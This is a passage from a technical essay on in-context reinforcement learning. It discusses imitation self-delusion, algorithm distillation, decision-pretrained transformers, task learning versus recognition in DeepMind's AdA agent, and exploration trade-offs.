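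An expert learns in advance where the prize is and always opens the right door. A network trains on records of many such games, which show the door and the result but not the advance information. Then the network plays by itself. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it gives each door a probability of 1/2, and chance picks the left one. Its memory now holds the same entry as a record in which the expert opened the left door. In all of those records the prize was on the left, so before the door has even opened, the network's probability for "left" jumps from 1/2 to 1:

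$$P(\text{prize left}\mid \text{left})=\frac{\tfrac12\times 1}{\tfrac12\times 1+\tfrac12\times 0}=1.$$

This is the right calculation for an expert's choice, because the expert opens the left door only when the prize is there. The network's choice has no such connection with the prize. If it picks left with probability *q*, it does so with probability *q* wherever the prize is, and *q* cancels out:

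$$P(\text{prize left}\mid do(\text{left}))=\frac{\tfrac12\times q}{\tfrac12\times q+\tfrac12\times q}=\frac12.$$

The notation *do*(left) denotes an intervention, an action the player chooses without knowing what the expert knew. An observed action can be evidence about whatever caused it, but the player can learn from its own intervention only by seeing the effects, here what is behind the door.

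One might expect the results to correct the error quickly, but a second example from Ortega and colleagues shows that they may not. A machine has five levers. The best one pays 75% of the time and the others 25%. The recorded expert knows which is best but pulls it only 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. From these figures one can work out how probable it is that a lever is the best one after a single pull:

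| | Pull treated as an expert's | Pull treated as the player's own |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pull | 20% | 20% |
| After the pull, before the result | 60% | 20% |
| The lever pays | 82% | 43% |
| The lever pays nothing | 33% | 8% |

A pull that gives no reward should lower the network's estimate of the lever's value. But if the network treats the pull as an expert's choice, it ends up with a higher estimate than before, despite the failure.

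Ortega and colleagues show three simulated games of 20 pulls for each calculation. When the player treated its own pulls as an expert's, it got stuck on a bad lever in two of the three games. In one of them, it pulled the same bad lever 19 times and collected five coins. When the player treated its pulls as interventions, it chose the best lever in at least eight of the last ten pulls in every game.

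Reinforcement learning avoids this error without treating actions specially. A network in training picks the left door without knowing where the prize is, so the prize is there in only half of the games where it picks left. The network learns from these frequencies, which match the *do* formula.

The same training should leave AdA with the opposite weakness, difficulty learning from another agent's choices when the rewards aren't shown. Suppose its memory contained a demonstration in which a teacher who knows the correct door goes to the left one, and the recording stops before the door opens. The teacher's choice shows which door is correct, but a network trained only on its own actions wouldn't have been taught to use that choice as evidence. AdA's demonstrations in XLand included the rewards, so they didn't test this.

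Imitation can also avoid the error if the expert is available during training. The network chooses an action, which goes into its memory, and the expert then shows what it would have done in the same situation. Training makes the network more likely to choose the expert's action. AdA's early training with a teacher network worked the same way, but that teacher had no private information about the task, so copying its choices would not have caused the error anyway.

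Recordings of an expert are not enough on their own. If the network picks the door on the right and the expert picked the one on the left, the recording doesn't show what the network would have found. Another recording may begin with the door on the right, but the expert may have opened it because the prize was in a different place in that game. Ortega and colleagues point out that more data doesn't help, even if it includes every possible sequence. Assumptions about what the expert knew are also needed, and in 2021 they called how to build these into training an open problem.

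They also apply the argument to language models. People write with knowledge and intentions that their text doesn't fully show, so a model that guesses at a fact may then read its own guess as if someone who knew had written it. They imagine a fast-food chatbot that says cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts a customer's correction that the menu has tacos instead, and goes back to cheeseburgers when the customer asks again. They ran no experiment on a language model, so this example is only an illustration. They also say the effect is small when the observations largely reveal the task, as a detailed prompt does.

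### Copying a learner's whole history

The error arises when the recorded player knows something that the record leaves out. A record of a beginner who starts from nothing leaves out much less of what the player knows. A few months before AdA, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on records of beginners improving, in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*.

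They ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm (the source) separately on thousands of tasks and saved its whole learning history for each one, from the first clumsy trials to the last competent ones. They then trained a transformer to predict each action from a stretch of history covering several trials. Because the source was improving, the next action tended to be slightly better than those in the context, so the transformer had to predict the improvement to predict the action well. The researchers then froze its weights and let it act on new tasks, with its own trials filling the context.

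In the Dark Room task, the agent has 20 steps to find an invisible goal on a nine-by-nine grid and observes only its own position. In Dark Key-to-Door, it has to find an invisible key and then an invisible door. There are 6,561 possible combinations of key and door locations, and the training histories covered fewer than 2,000 of them. Watermaze is a 3D version in which the agent receives camera images and has to find a hidden platform.

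The transformer improved over successive trials on all of these. On the grid tasks it matched a network trained with RL², and on Watermaze it came within 13% of that network, although the transformer never interacted with a task during training. It needed a window of two to four trials to learn near-optimally in context.

Laskin and colleagues also trained a transformer only on expert records. It failed to explore in most settings, as the two-doors argument predicts. Experts walk straight to a goal whose location they already know, so a network that copies them may pick a place at random and then treat its own path as evidence that the goal is there.

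*Caution when interpreting DeepMind's In-context RL paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a simpler reason for the same failure. Every trial in the expert records ends in reward, so the network has no chance to learn what to do after a failed trial. The post also argues that the successful transformer may have learned very little. The Dark Room tasks differ only in where the goal is, so the transformer only needs to return to where it last found a reward, or wander if it hasn't found one. On this view, the experiments don't show that the transformer learned a general learning algorithm. The objection is strong for the grid tasks, since Laskin and colleagues didn't test whether their transformer could learn a different type of task.

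Imitation can produce a more flexible learner than reward does, as a separate experiment by Laskin and colleagues suggests. They used ten-lever machines on which the better levers were usually odd-numbered during training and even-numbered during testing. A transformer trained to imitate UCB, a standard method that chooses the lever with the highest plausible reward given the results so far, did nearly as well as UCB in the test. The RL² networks, which were trained on reward, did worse, probably because their training had biased them towards odd levers, whereas UCB has no such bias.

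The transformer also needed less experience than its source, although the source reached slightly higher scores in the end. The speed came from how the researchers prepared the records, so it doesn't necessarily mean that a copy can beat the original. For the grid tasks, the source ran 100 copies of the player in parallel and learned from all of them, while each record followed only one copy. The player in the record therefore improved faster than it could have from its own trials alone. The researchers got a similar gain from a single-player source by keeping only every tenth trial.

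In *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026) derive that a perfectly trained copy would infer the task from the history, then act as the source would on that task. They define the source as a rule that chooses actions from the history alone. Given the complete history, the source therefore acts the same way whatever the task is, and the formula reduces to the source's own choice. A perfect copy with a complete memory would learn exactly as well as its source.

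Real copies have a limited window. A player late in training acts on what it learned long before that window begins, so its actions again reflect knowledge missing from the visible record, and some of the two-doors error could return.

Ma and colleagues extend the context window by compressing older experience into a fixed number of summary vectors. They tested the method on a slot machine task with 50 pulls, a stretch of meaningless steps, and then another 50 pulls. A transformer with a short window lost the information from the first 50 pulls and had to explore again. The version with summaries was trained with 50 meaningless steps and still matched the bandit algorithm UCB when there were 200. A transformer with a long ordinary window did much worse when the delay was longer than in training.

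### Predicting the best action

A network can be trained to choose different actions from those of the player in its context. In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained a decision-pretrained transformer to predict the best action for a task, given a set of interactions with that task and a current situation. In the two-doors game, if the context shows that somebody opened the left door and found nothing, the correct answer is "right". *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) treats this as one case of a general method in which one algorithm gathers the interactions and another supplies the actions to predict.

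For their bandit tests, Lee and colleagues chose the actions in the context at random and used their knowledge of the best lever only to set the correct answer. The results were therefore the only evidence in the context about the task, and the transformer could not learn to treat the choice of a lever as a sign of its quality.

On a new machine, the transformer starts with an empty context. It draws an action from its predicted probabilities, adds the action and result to the context, and repeats. At first the probabilities are spread across the levers, so it tries several, then settles on one as results come in. Lee and colleagues prove that this procedure is equivalent to Thompson sampling under certain conditions. On five-lever machines, the transformer explored about as well as hand-designed methods, although nobody had trained it to explore.

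The transformer can also do better than the algorithm that gathered its training data. In one experiment, the rewards of different levers followed a shared linear pattern, so pulling one lever gave information about others. The data-gathering algorithm ignored this pattern, but the transformer learned to use it and matched a method built for linear problems.

Training the decision-pretrained transformer requires knowing the best action for every training task. Lee and colleagues suggest finding it by running a slow but reliable algorithm on each task. Ma and colleagues saw the effect of training on these actions in Dark Key-to-Door, where the decision-pretrained transformer earned more reward than either version of algorithm distillation. They attribute algorithm distillation's lower scores to its poor source algorithm.

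Best-action answers also leave out any action whose only use is to provide information, such as pulling the eleventh lever in the 2016 task. The decision-pretrained transformer would learn almost never to take such an action, as would a network that imitates experts.

*Towards Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Large Decision Models* (Kulak, 2026) extended imitation to a much wider range of tasks. The model, LDM-v0, has 308 million weights, somewhat fewer than AdA. Its training data came from about 3,000 environments, including video games, robot control, stock trading and inventory management. Kulak trained separate agents on each environment by reinforcement and kept the ones that came within 5% of the best. The final version of each agent then supplied an action for every observation recorded during its training. LDM-v0 learned to predict these actions, so it copied what the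 agents had learned and not their exploration.

The single model matched the specialised agents on about 1,000 environments and reached more than 80% of their performance on over 1,600. Making it larger helped up to 308 million weights, but a version with 736 million was hardly better. These results come mainly from the environments it trained on, and Kulak leaves adaptation to new ones for later work. They show that one network can learn a great many skills by imitation, but not whether LDM-v0 can learn a new skill from its context, the ability AdA's training was designed to produce.

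### Can a frozen network copy years of learning?

All of these experiments involve short learning histories on fairly simple tasks. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that the approach can't work for long histories. Byrnes uses "continual learning" to mean learning in which new knowledge builds on earlier new knowledge, as when a person spends 20 years becoming an expert, or when DeepMind's AlphaZero goes from random moves to mastery by playing itself.

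Byrnes imagines a transformer that watches another network learn the Atari game Breakout by changing its weights at each of a million steps. The transformer's weights are then frozen, and it has to take over from the learner. To keep improving as the learner would have, it must reproduce in its activations what the learner does through millions of weight changes. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could search all possible programs until it found the learning algorithm. A transformer can only find the closest match among the functions it can compute, and Byrnes doubts that these include a full learning algorithm.

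Byrnes accepts that a frozen network can imitate a small number of weight updates, and that future language models might match what people can work out in about a minute. AdA improves within minutes, so its results are close to what Byrnes already accepts and provide little evidence about learning that goes on for years.

Several replies to the post dispute where the limit comes from. One points out that a language model can write notes and read them later, so it doesn't have to do all its learning in a single pass through the network. The stored activations from those notes could serve much the same purpose as updated weights. Byrnes answers with a thought experiment about a model that was never trained on linear algebra and is given a textbook on it in its context. To understand eigenvectors, the model must first understand matrices, and it has to rebuild all of those ideas within a limited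 number of layers every time it produces a word. In his view, notes only add more text that the model has to process in the same way. The other side replies that training on reward could teach a model to write notes that its early layers can use straight away. Nobody had run the experiment when Byrnes wrote.

Another reply is that the real limit is the transformer's depth. A network with a fixed number of layers can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence, whether it learned from imitation or from reward. If this is right, the argument applies to AdA too. AdA has six blocks, and the last block's results can reach the first only through AdA's actions and their effects on the world. Victor Levoso makes a similar objection in a comment on the Alignment Forum, saying that Byrnes treats the flaws of language models that imitate people badly as flaws of imitation itself.

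Byrnes also proposes cutting off the training records well before the source algorithm has finished learning, then testing whether the copy goes on to beat everything it was shown. One commenter offered a paper as an example of such a copy, but withdrew the claim about its main graph after Byrnes questioned it. Another commenter had trained a small recurrent network to copy UCB for 50 pulls and found that it kept learning up to the hundredth. The network did continue past its training records, but UCB is a simple rule that a network can apply repeatedly. The linear-bandit transformer beat the player in its data, but it had learned from the correct answers, which a copy of a learner doesn't get.

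### Language models that learn from reward

The contrast between a text predictor and a reward-trained agent fits GPT-3 and AdA well. It fits current language models less well, because developers now usually follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces text and receives a reward for the outcome. The model then learns from its own words, as AdA learned from its own actions, which should weaken its tendency to treat those words as someone else's knowledge.

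Most of this training rewards each attempt separately, so the model gets no credit for a discovery that helps it succeed in a later attempt. Language models can also be trained with rewards that span several attempts. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) rewarded pretrained language models for their total successes over three trials of the same task, with the earlier trials still in the context. This is essentially AdA's objective applied to a network that first learned from text.

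AdA didn't learn only from reward either, since it also learned from a teacher early in training. The argument from interventions and delayed reward therefore distinguishes training signals rather than kinds of learner, because one network can learn from several signals. A language model trained like AdA, with reward added up across trials, has the same incentive to gather information early, whatever it learned from text beforehand.

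## Does the agent learn new rules or recognise familiar ones?

Either task learning or task recognition could explain why AdA's scores rise over a few trials on tasks that were not in its training. In task learning, AdA would use its experience from those trials to learn a rule it had not learned in training. In task recognition, it would use that experience to identify which familiar task it faces, then do what worked on that task in training.

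Suppose two objects vanish when AdA brings them together. If AdA learns new rules, it remembers that this pair vanishes and tries another. If it recognises familiar ones, it takes the event as a clue that it is in one of the training tasks where this pair is a dead end, and switches to the solution that worked in those tasks. Both kinds of agent behave alike on familiar kinds of task. They differ when the solution is unlike any in training, or when what happens contradicts what training made likely. An agent that recognises rules then keeps doing what worked in training, while one that learns them changes its behaviour to fit what it observes, perhaps slowly.

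The Bayesian account blurs the distinction between learning and recognition, because its ideal agent only updates the probabilities of tasks in its training distribution. With only two tasks in that distribution, the agent is plainly recognising which one it faces. But if the distribution covers every combination of XLand's rules, the agent has to work out each rule from evidence, and it would be odd not to call that learning. Experiments can measure how far a task can differ from AdA's training tasks before AdA fails to adapt, which is a more definite question.

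### How new the test tasks are

AdA can't have solved the 1,000 generated test tasks by recalling stored solutions to those exact tasks. None has the same goal and rules as a training task, and all are set in new landscapes. AdA also practised fewer than one in 500 of the 25 billion tasks in its training pool. It trained on each task it selected for 30 trials of at least 75 steps, so its 100 billion steps covered at most 44 million tasks.

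However, the test tasks are made of familiar parts. They come from the same generator as the training tasks, with the same twelve kinds of object and the same few relations. A rule has only about a thousand possible conditions, and each of the pool's 500,000 games has at least one rule, so the average condition appears in the pool hundreds of times. The effects are familiar too, since a rule can only remove objects and create others. AdA also doesn't have to discover that hidden rules exist, because its inputs include a marker for each one.

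On these tasks, AdA has to work out which familiar parts are present and how they fit together. Its success can't come from recognising whole tasks, but it doesn't show that AdA could learn a kind of rule the generator never produces.

### Tasks that call for unusual behavior

Some of the hand-written tasks are further from the training distribution. In Push, Don't Lift, hidden rules destroy any object that the player lifts. Such rules are not new, since "hold" is one of XLand's four relations and many training tasks have rules that destroy useful objects. But the solution, pushing the cubes, is unusual because the vast majority of training tasks require lifting. The task therefore tests whether an agent can drop a habit more than whether it can learn a new kind of rule.

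Spacer Tool is more demanding. The player has to bring two objects close together, but lifting them or touching them with its body destroys them, so it has to push them with a third object. People solved this task and AdA did not. AdA may have failed to discover the solution, failed to understand it, or lacked the physical skill to carry it out, so the result is not clear evidence of a failure to learn.

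*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* reports that a copy of AdA fine-tuned on the hand-written tasks also failed at Spacer Tool, probably because an agent that never reaches the goal gets no reward to learn from. AdA still failed after being shown a person's successful demonstration, which removed the need to discover the solution. The remaining problem could be understanding or physical skill, and the experiment can't separate them.

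The human demonstration did help in the yellow cube task, but AdA was already good at turning right, whereas it had almost never needed to use one object to move another. This evidence suggests that experience within an episode can change which of its existing skills AdA uses, but there is no sign that it can teach AdA a new one.

People who succeeded at Spacer Tool may also have recognised a familiar situation, because they had been pushing objects with other objects since childhood. Their success therefore doesn't show that they learned to use tools in a few minutes. The comparison shows that people know more kinds of solution than AdA, but not whether they are better at learning new ones.

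### More tasks and more varied tasks

A network trained repeatedly on the same few tasks can store their solutions in its weights. A larger variety of tasks makes this harder and favours learning from experience. This may be why networks scored higher after training on the pool of 25 billion tasks than on the pool of 200 million, most clearly at the 20th percentile. The larger pool helped a network with 75M transformer weights more than one with 23M, and the Adaptive Agents Team suspects that large networks are especially prone to overfitting a small pool.

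It may seem strange that 200 million tasks could be too few, because even in this smaller pool few tasks can have come up twice. These networks trained for 25 billion steps and spent between 2,250 and 54,000 steps on each task they selected, so they trained on roughly 11 million tasks at most.

But the games and landscapes did come up repeatedly. The smaller pool combines 50,000 games with 4,000 landscapes, and the larger one combines 500,000 games with 50,000 landscapes. A game in the smaller pool came up at least nine times on average, about ten times as often as a game in the larger pool. The number of distinct games and landscapes is therefore a better measure of variety than the number of tasks. Because the team changed the number of games and the number of landscapes together, the result doesn't show which mattered.

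The empty-room experiment, in which scores fell once networks grew beyond 42 million transformer weights, varied the landscapes but not the number of games. Both groups of networks trained on 50,000 games, one group in 4,000 landscapes and the other in a single room with 5,000 starting arrangements of objects.

This evidence is weaker than it appears. Only one of the empty-room networks had more than 42M parameters, and it had 57M. The two groups also had very different teachers, since the empty-room teacher came from a line of more than six generations that began in XLand 1.0. Because both groups had the same number of games, the experiment does not test how many different rules an agent must encounter before it learns to discover new ones.

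### From memorising to learning

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) ran a cleaner experiment on the number of tasks, using image classification, in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*. They made each task from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, by scrambling the images with a random linear transformation and shuffling the labels, so that all the 3s might be labelled 7. The transformer received a series of scrambled images with their labels and had to predict the label of the next image. Its weights stayed fixed during testing, as AdA's do.

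They then varied the number of training tasks and measured how much the transformer's accuracy improved over the series. With enough capacity, it went through three stages:

| Training tasks | Practised tasks | New scramblings of the same images | Scramblings of other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Accurate from the start, no improvement | No improvement | No improvement |
| More | Improves with examples | No improvement | No improvement |
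| Many | Improves with examples | Improves with examples | Improves with examples |

When trained on few tasks, the transformer memorised them all. When trained on more, it used the examples to identify which training task it had been given. It needed at least 8,192 training tasks and a large enough network to learn tasks it had not been trained on.

After this training on digits, the transformer could learn to classify pictures of clothing. It was right 62% of the time after 99 labelled examples, compared with 10% for guessing. An ordinary classifier that adjusted its weights after each of the same examples reached 51%. The transformer reached only 19% on small colour photographs, so its general method was still weak.

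By the standard of this experiment, AdA does more than identify practised tasks, because it also improves at new ones. But two XLand tasks may differ by a single colour, whereas different scramblings of the digits have almost nothing in common pixel by pixel. The generated test tasks correspond to an easier version of the third column of the table. AdA has not been tested at large scale on the case in the last column, where both the tasks and the material they are made from are new.

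More variety also makes training harder. Kirsch and colleagues found that the transformer often made almost no progress for a long time, in one case about 35,000 training steps, before it suddenly began to learn from examples. Adding tasks lengthened this delay. Shuffling the labels the same way in part of each training batch removed the delay, apparently because the transformer could first memorise something easy. A network that fails to adapt after training on very varied tasks may therefore not have been trained for long enough.

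### Swapping the rewards

Another way to tell learning from recognition is to reverse a rule that always held in training. *Automating AI Research* (Kirsch, 2025) describes a grid world that contains a heart worth +1 and a trap worth −1. A recurrent network trained in the style of the 2016 papers learned to go straight to the heart. When the experimenters swapped the two rewards, the network kept collecting the heart and losing points. It received the rewards as input, but in training it had never needed to use them to find out which object was good.

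A second agent did adapt to the swap. It consisted of many copies of one small recurrent network, all with the same weights, so it treated every input the same way and couldn't have a built-in expectation that hearts are good. It began each run with a reward near zero and had to discover which object to collect, whether or not the rewards had been swapped, so it was slower than the ordinary network in the familiar version. Correct built-in expectations make an agent fast, which is a reason not to take AdA's speed alone as evidence of a general learning ability.

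XLand's random goals prevent some expectations of this kind from forming, since a yellow sphere may be the target in one task and useless in the next. But the generator doesn't vary everything, and lifting things is nearly always useful in XLand, just as hearts were always good in the grid world. An agent can store in its weights whatever stays the same across training tasks, but it has to learn the rest in context.

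Kirsch shows this with a simulated four-legged robot called Ant. A transformer learned by imitating recorded histories of agents as they improved. After training on one direction of movement, it could improve in that direction but couldn't learn the other. After training on both, it could adapt to either, although in some runs it mistook one for the other and kept going the wrong way. Kirsch suspects it settled on a direction early and then ignored the rewards, as a pure recogniser would.

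Kirsch randomly scrambled the robot's observations and actions in many ways, so that no fixed set of movements could work for all of them. This changed the result, as it had with images. A transformer trained on these variants improved within its context on the scrambled Ant and, to some extent, on a robot arm, a two-legged runner and a pole-balancing task. It often learned from less experience than the standard algorithm PPO, but it stopped improving early and ended with much lower scores.

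Mathematics can show that learning across such different tasks is possible in principle with one set of weights. He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *One for All*, constructed weights for a transformer that estimates how much future reward each situation will bring. Each layer improves the estimates $v$ with the update

$$v_{k+1}(s_i)=v_k(s_i)+\alpha_k\sum_j b_k^{(j)}\,\kappa(s_j,s_i),\qquad b_k^{(j)}=r_j+\gamma v_k(s_{j+1})-v_k(s_j).$$

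Here $s_j$ is a situation in the context, $r_j$ is the reward that followed it, $\alpha_k$ is a step size and $\kappa$ measures how similar two situations are. The error $b$ is positive when the outcome was better than estimated, and the update then raises the estimates for similar situations. The weights don't depend on the task, but the method works well only where $\kappa$ is a suitable measure of similarity. It estimates rewards for a fixed way of behaving and doesn't choose actions. He and colleagues show that a transformer can contain part of a general learning method, but they don't show that AdA does.

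### Flipped labels in language models

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, ran a similar test on language models by replacing the correct labels of the examples in a prompt with random ones. Accuracy barely fell on many classification tasks. The models must have used the examples mainly to identify the kind of task, the possible answers and the format, and relied on their training for the rest.

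Larger language models depend less on what they learned in training. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels on the examples, so that positive film reviews, for instance, were labelled "negative". Small models mostly kept to the usual meaning, while the largest ones often followed the reversed labels. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) compared random labels, which let a model recognise the task but not learn it, with arbitrary symbols, whose meaning it can learn only from the examples. The ability to learn the symbols grew with model size and the number of examples, much more than the ability to recognise tasks did.

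These models are far weaker than those of 2026, and a reversed label is a very simple new rule. Translating an unfamiliar language requires many new rules at once. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023), Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues gave language models reference material on Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. The best model translated to some extent, but less well than a person who had studied the same material. It could draw on its training on other languages, but it had to get the Kalamang words from its context.

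Language models can therefore both learn new rules and recognise familiar ones, and the balance depends on the model and the task. The large language models followed reversed labels, whereas the small recurrent network ignored reversed rewards. But the language models were also vastly larger and had much more varied training, so this difference doesn't show that training on prediction produces better learners than training on reward.

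### Open versions of XLand

XLand was still unavailable to outside researchers when *XLand-MiniGrid* appeared in December 2023. This open version uses flat grids, with seven types of tile in ten colours. It comes with four collections of a million tasks each, two of which also have versions with three million. Some tasks have up to 18 rules. The tasks include dead ends, and each useful object exists only once, so a single mistake can ruin a trial.

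Some of its features make it a better test of rule learning than XLand. It hides the goal and moves the objects to new random positions at every reset, so remembering where an object was doesn't help in the next trial. The time limit is also too short for an agent without memory to succeed by trying everything in each trial. A rising score is then stronger evidence that the agent has learned something about the rules or the goal. In the designers' first experiments, a recurrent network trained by reinforcement struggled even on the least varied tasks and generalised poorly to new ones.

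In *XLand-100B*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2024) used these grid worlds to test methods that learn by imitation. They recorded the full learning histories of agents on 28,876 tasks with up to nine rules, a total of 2.5 billion trials, which took 50,000 GPU hours. They then tried algorithm distillation, which copies the way an agent improves, and the decision-pretrained transformer, which predicts the best action. Both struggled to generalise to new and varied tasks.

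The number of tasks was more than three times the 8,192 that were enough for scrambled digits, so no single threshold applies to every kind of task. All the recordings also came from a single-room layout, which may have limited their variety, as in AdA's empty room.

The imitators seem to have struggled because they had to infer the rules from experience. To make the recordings, Nikulin and colleagues first trained an agent on 65,000 tasks with the goal and rules in full view. It did quite well on new tasks at the first attempt, so it could handle new combinations of rules when it could read them. The imitators also learned by a different method, so the comparison isn't exact, but it agrees with the results from Alchemy, where the small transformer failed to learn the hidden chemistry.

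### How long the improvement lasts

An agent that only recognises tasks should stop discovering anything once it has identified the task, although it may still become quicker, while an agent with a general learning method should keep learning as long as there is more to learn. AdA stopped improving at 13 trials, about twice as many as in its longest training episodes.

The tasks didn't impose this limit, since agents trained on up to 24 trials with a longer memory kept improving for over 30 minutes, or up to 48 trials of 40 seconds. The Adaptive Agents Team used networks with 23M transformer weights and extended their memory from 1,800 to 7,200 steps. To do this, they added a small recurrent network that summarised recent events, so the transformer needed to store only every fourth step.

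Longer training episodes made the largest difference, and helped even without the longer memory. The longer memory alone did not help, because an agent trained on short episodes had never learned to use it. AdA's method of adapting is therefore partly fitted to the length of its training episodes. UCB, the hand-designed method for choosing levers, has no such limit, since it applies the same rule however many pulls it has made.

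The team concludes that these agents combine information from many trials and don't just repeat or adjust what they did in the last one. This makes a simple form of recognition less likely. But the scores don't show how much of the later improvement came from discovering rules and how much from better routes and handling, which a player can keep refining long after learning every rule.

### A test that would separate the two

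An experimenter would have to leave a kind of rule out of training to settle the question, while ensuring that the agent could see the rule's effects and had the skills to use it. Spacer Tool does not meet the last requirement. The generator in *XLand-MiniGrid* can produce custom sets of tasks, so a university laboratory could run such an experiment.

For example, training could include only tasks in which objects of the same colour never combine into anything useful. The test world would contain two objects in each of three colours, and one of the three matching pairs would produce the goal object. With 15 possible pairs and no dead ends, a player with no expectations who tried pairs in random order would need eight attempts on average to find the right one. A player that expected matching pairs to be useless and tried them last would need 14 on average. An agent that relied completely on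 its training might never try them.

The number of attempts would measure how strongly the agent expected matching pairs to fail. To test learning separately, the experimenter could show the agent the right pair combining during the first trial, then move all the objects. An agent that can learn the new rule should bring the same two objects together in the second trial, while one that can only recognise familiar tasks should go back to the mixed pairs.

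A second agent whose training included matching pairs would show how well the network can do when the rule is familiar. Repeating the experiment with thousands and then millions of training games would show whether the ability to learn the missing rule appears as variety increases, as it did with the scrambled digits. DeepMind reported no such test for AdA.

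## Does it explore in order to learn?

AdA discovers which combinations of objects work by trying them. A player could do this just by choosing whatever seems most likely to bring reward at the moment and learning from the results. Or it could choose an option that looks worse now because the result will help it later. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) counts this second kind of choice as exploration, which it defines as making decisions that may be worse in the short term in order to gather information. A rising score across trials doesn't show which kind of player AdA is, because both kinds improve.

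### A safe option and an unknown one

Suppose a player can take only one of two options in each trial of a task. The safe option always gives a reward of 0.5. The unknown option has a 0.4 probability of being one that gives a reward of 1 every time throughout the episode. Otherwise, it gives nothing throughout the episode.

A player with a single trial should take the safe option, which is worth 0.5, because the unknown option is worth only 0.4 on average. A player with eight trials should test the unknown option first. If it gives a reward, the player keeps taking it, and if it doesn't, the player goes back to the safe one. Each later trial is then worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 on average.

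| | First trial | Each later trial | Total over eight trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the safe option | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Test the unknown option first | 0.4 | 0.7 | 5.3 |

Even with two trials, testing gives a higher total score than not testing, 1.1 against 1.0. A good player that knows how many trials it has will therefore score lower in the first trial of a long episode than in a one-trial episode. Here its first-trial score drops from 0.5 to 0.4 because it gives up some reward to get information. An experimenter can look for this drop without knowing how the player works internally.

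### AdA's first trial

AdA has the information it would need to make this choice, since its inputs show how many trials remain.

In an appendix to *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, the Adaptive Agents Team compared AdA's first-trial scores in one-trial and eight-trial episodes on the 1,000 generated test tasks. The team plotted each set of scores from lowest to highest, and the two curves overlap almost perfectly. The team concludes that AdA doesn't use its knowledge of the number of trials to change its behavior in any way that affects its score.

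AdA's one-trial scores also matched those of the agent trained only on single trials, which had no later trials to gather information for. This makes it less likely that AdA had learned to give up reward in both cases. Together, the two comparisons suggest that AdA gives up little or no first-trial reward for information on these tasks.

The test has three limitations. Because the curves show sorted scores, gains on some tasks could mask losses on others. Eight trials is also more than AdA had in training, so a comparison with six would have been fairer. And the test can't detect exploration that doesn't reduce reward, such as looking around when no reward is available.

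### Why AdA might not pay for information

The first of the team's two explanations is that AdA's behavior may be the best possible in XLand, because giving up reward to gain information may not increase the total reward there. This is plausible for most of the tasks. The player usually earns nothing until it has made the goal object, so it has no safe option to give up, and the actions that might reveal a rule are mostly the ones that might reach the goal. In Two Doors, for instance, the player has time to check only one door per trial, and checking either door gives it both a reasonable chance of reaching the goal and useful information.

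Some tasks do offer a choice more like the one in the example. In Crafting Tree, Hidden Shortcut, the player can read a chain of rules that leads to the goal object, but one hidden rule provides a faster way. A player with only one trial may do best to follow the chain it knows, while a player with eight could use part of the first to look for a faster way. The published first-trial comparison covers the generated tasks, so it doesn't show what AdA does in this one.

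The second explanation is that training discouraged such sacrifices. AdA learned from the reward in every trial, and the discount factor reduced the value of later rewards. In the example, if only the last trial had counted, testing the unknown option in the first trial wouldn't have lowered the total. When every trial counts, the test lowers the total by 0.1, but that is small beside the later gain of 0.2 per trial. So counting every reward weakens the incentive to test the option but doesn't by itself remove it.

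Discounting can remove the incentive to explore. If the trials have the maximum length and each trial's reward arrives all at once, a discount factor of 0.999 leaves the seven later gains worth about 0.5, still five times the reward lost by exploring. With a factor of 0.99, they are worth about 0.01, and the player should take the safe option however many trials it has.

Another possibility is that the objective favoured giving up reward for information in some tasks, but training failed to find a policy that does so. The team allows for this when it mentions a limitation of its training procedure. Training had already failed in this way with the *RL²* network on the machine with 50 levers.

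XLand could provide a cleaner test. Each task would have a yellow cube in plain view, 20 seconds' walk away in a 40-second trial, so that fetching it earns about half the possible reward. In the other direction, just out of sight, there would be a second yellow cube in 40% of tasks and nothing in the rest. One-way drops on both sides would make the choice final for that trial. After training on many such tasks, an agent with one trial should walk to the visible cube, and an agent with eight should check the hidden spot first. If the first choice still didn't depend on the number of trials, the explanation would have to be the training, because an agent with eight trials would clearly earn more by risking the first one to check the hidden spot.

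### What "hypothesis-driven exploration" can mean

Given this result, the team's phrase for AdA's early trials, "hypothesis-driven exploration", should be read modestly. In Wrong Pair Disappears, a player that always tried the combination most likely to bring an immediate reward, based on everything it had seen so far, would behave much as AdA does. It would bring two objects together, see them vanish, and try a different pair next time. Its attempts would test guesses about the rules even though it made them only for the reward.

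A player that always picks the best-looking option can do well in XLand because the rules work the same way every time, so clearly seeing two objects vanish once is usually enough to learn the rule. It does much worse where results vary by chance. Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested such a player, called Greedy, as a baseline on a machine with five buttons. The best button gives a reward 60% of the time, and the other four do so 40% of the time. Greedy presses each button once, then always presses the one with the highest average so far. In 40% of games, the best button gives no reward on its first press, and in 87% of those games at least one other button has given one. That other button's average can never fall to zero, so Greedy never returns to the best one. Greedy fails this way in about 35% of games.

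AdA can therefore explore well in XLand without giving up reward to gain information. The small recurrent network of 2016 did give up reward for information when it pulled the eleventh lever, but the evidence doesn't show that AdA ever does.

### Language models on the five-button machine

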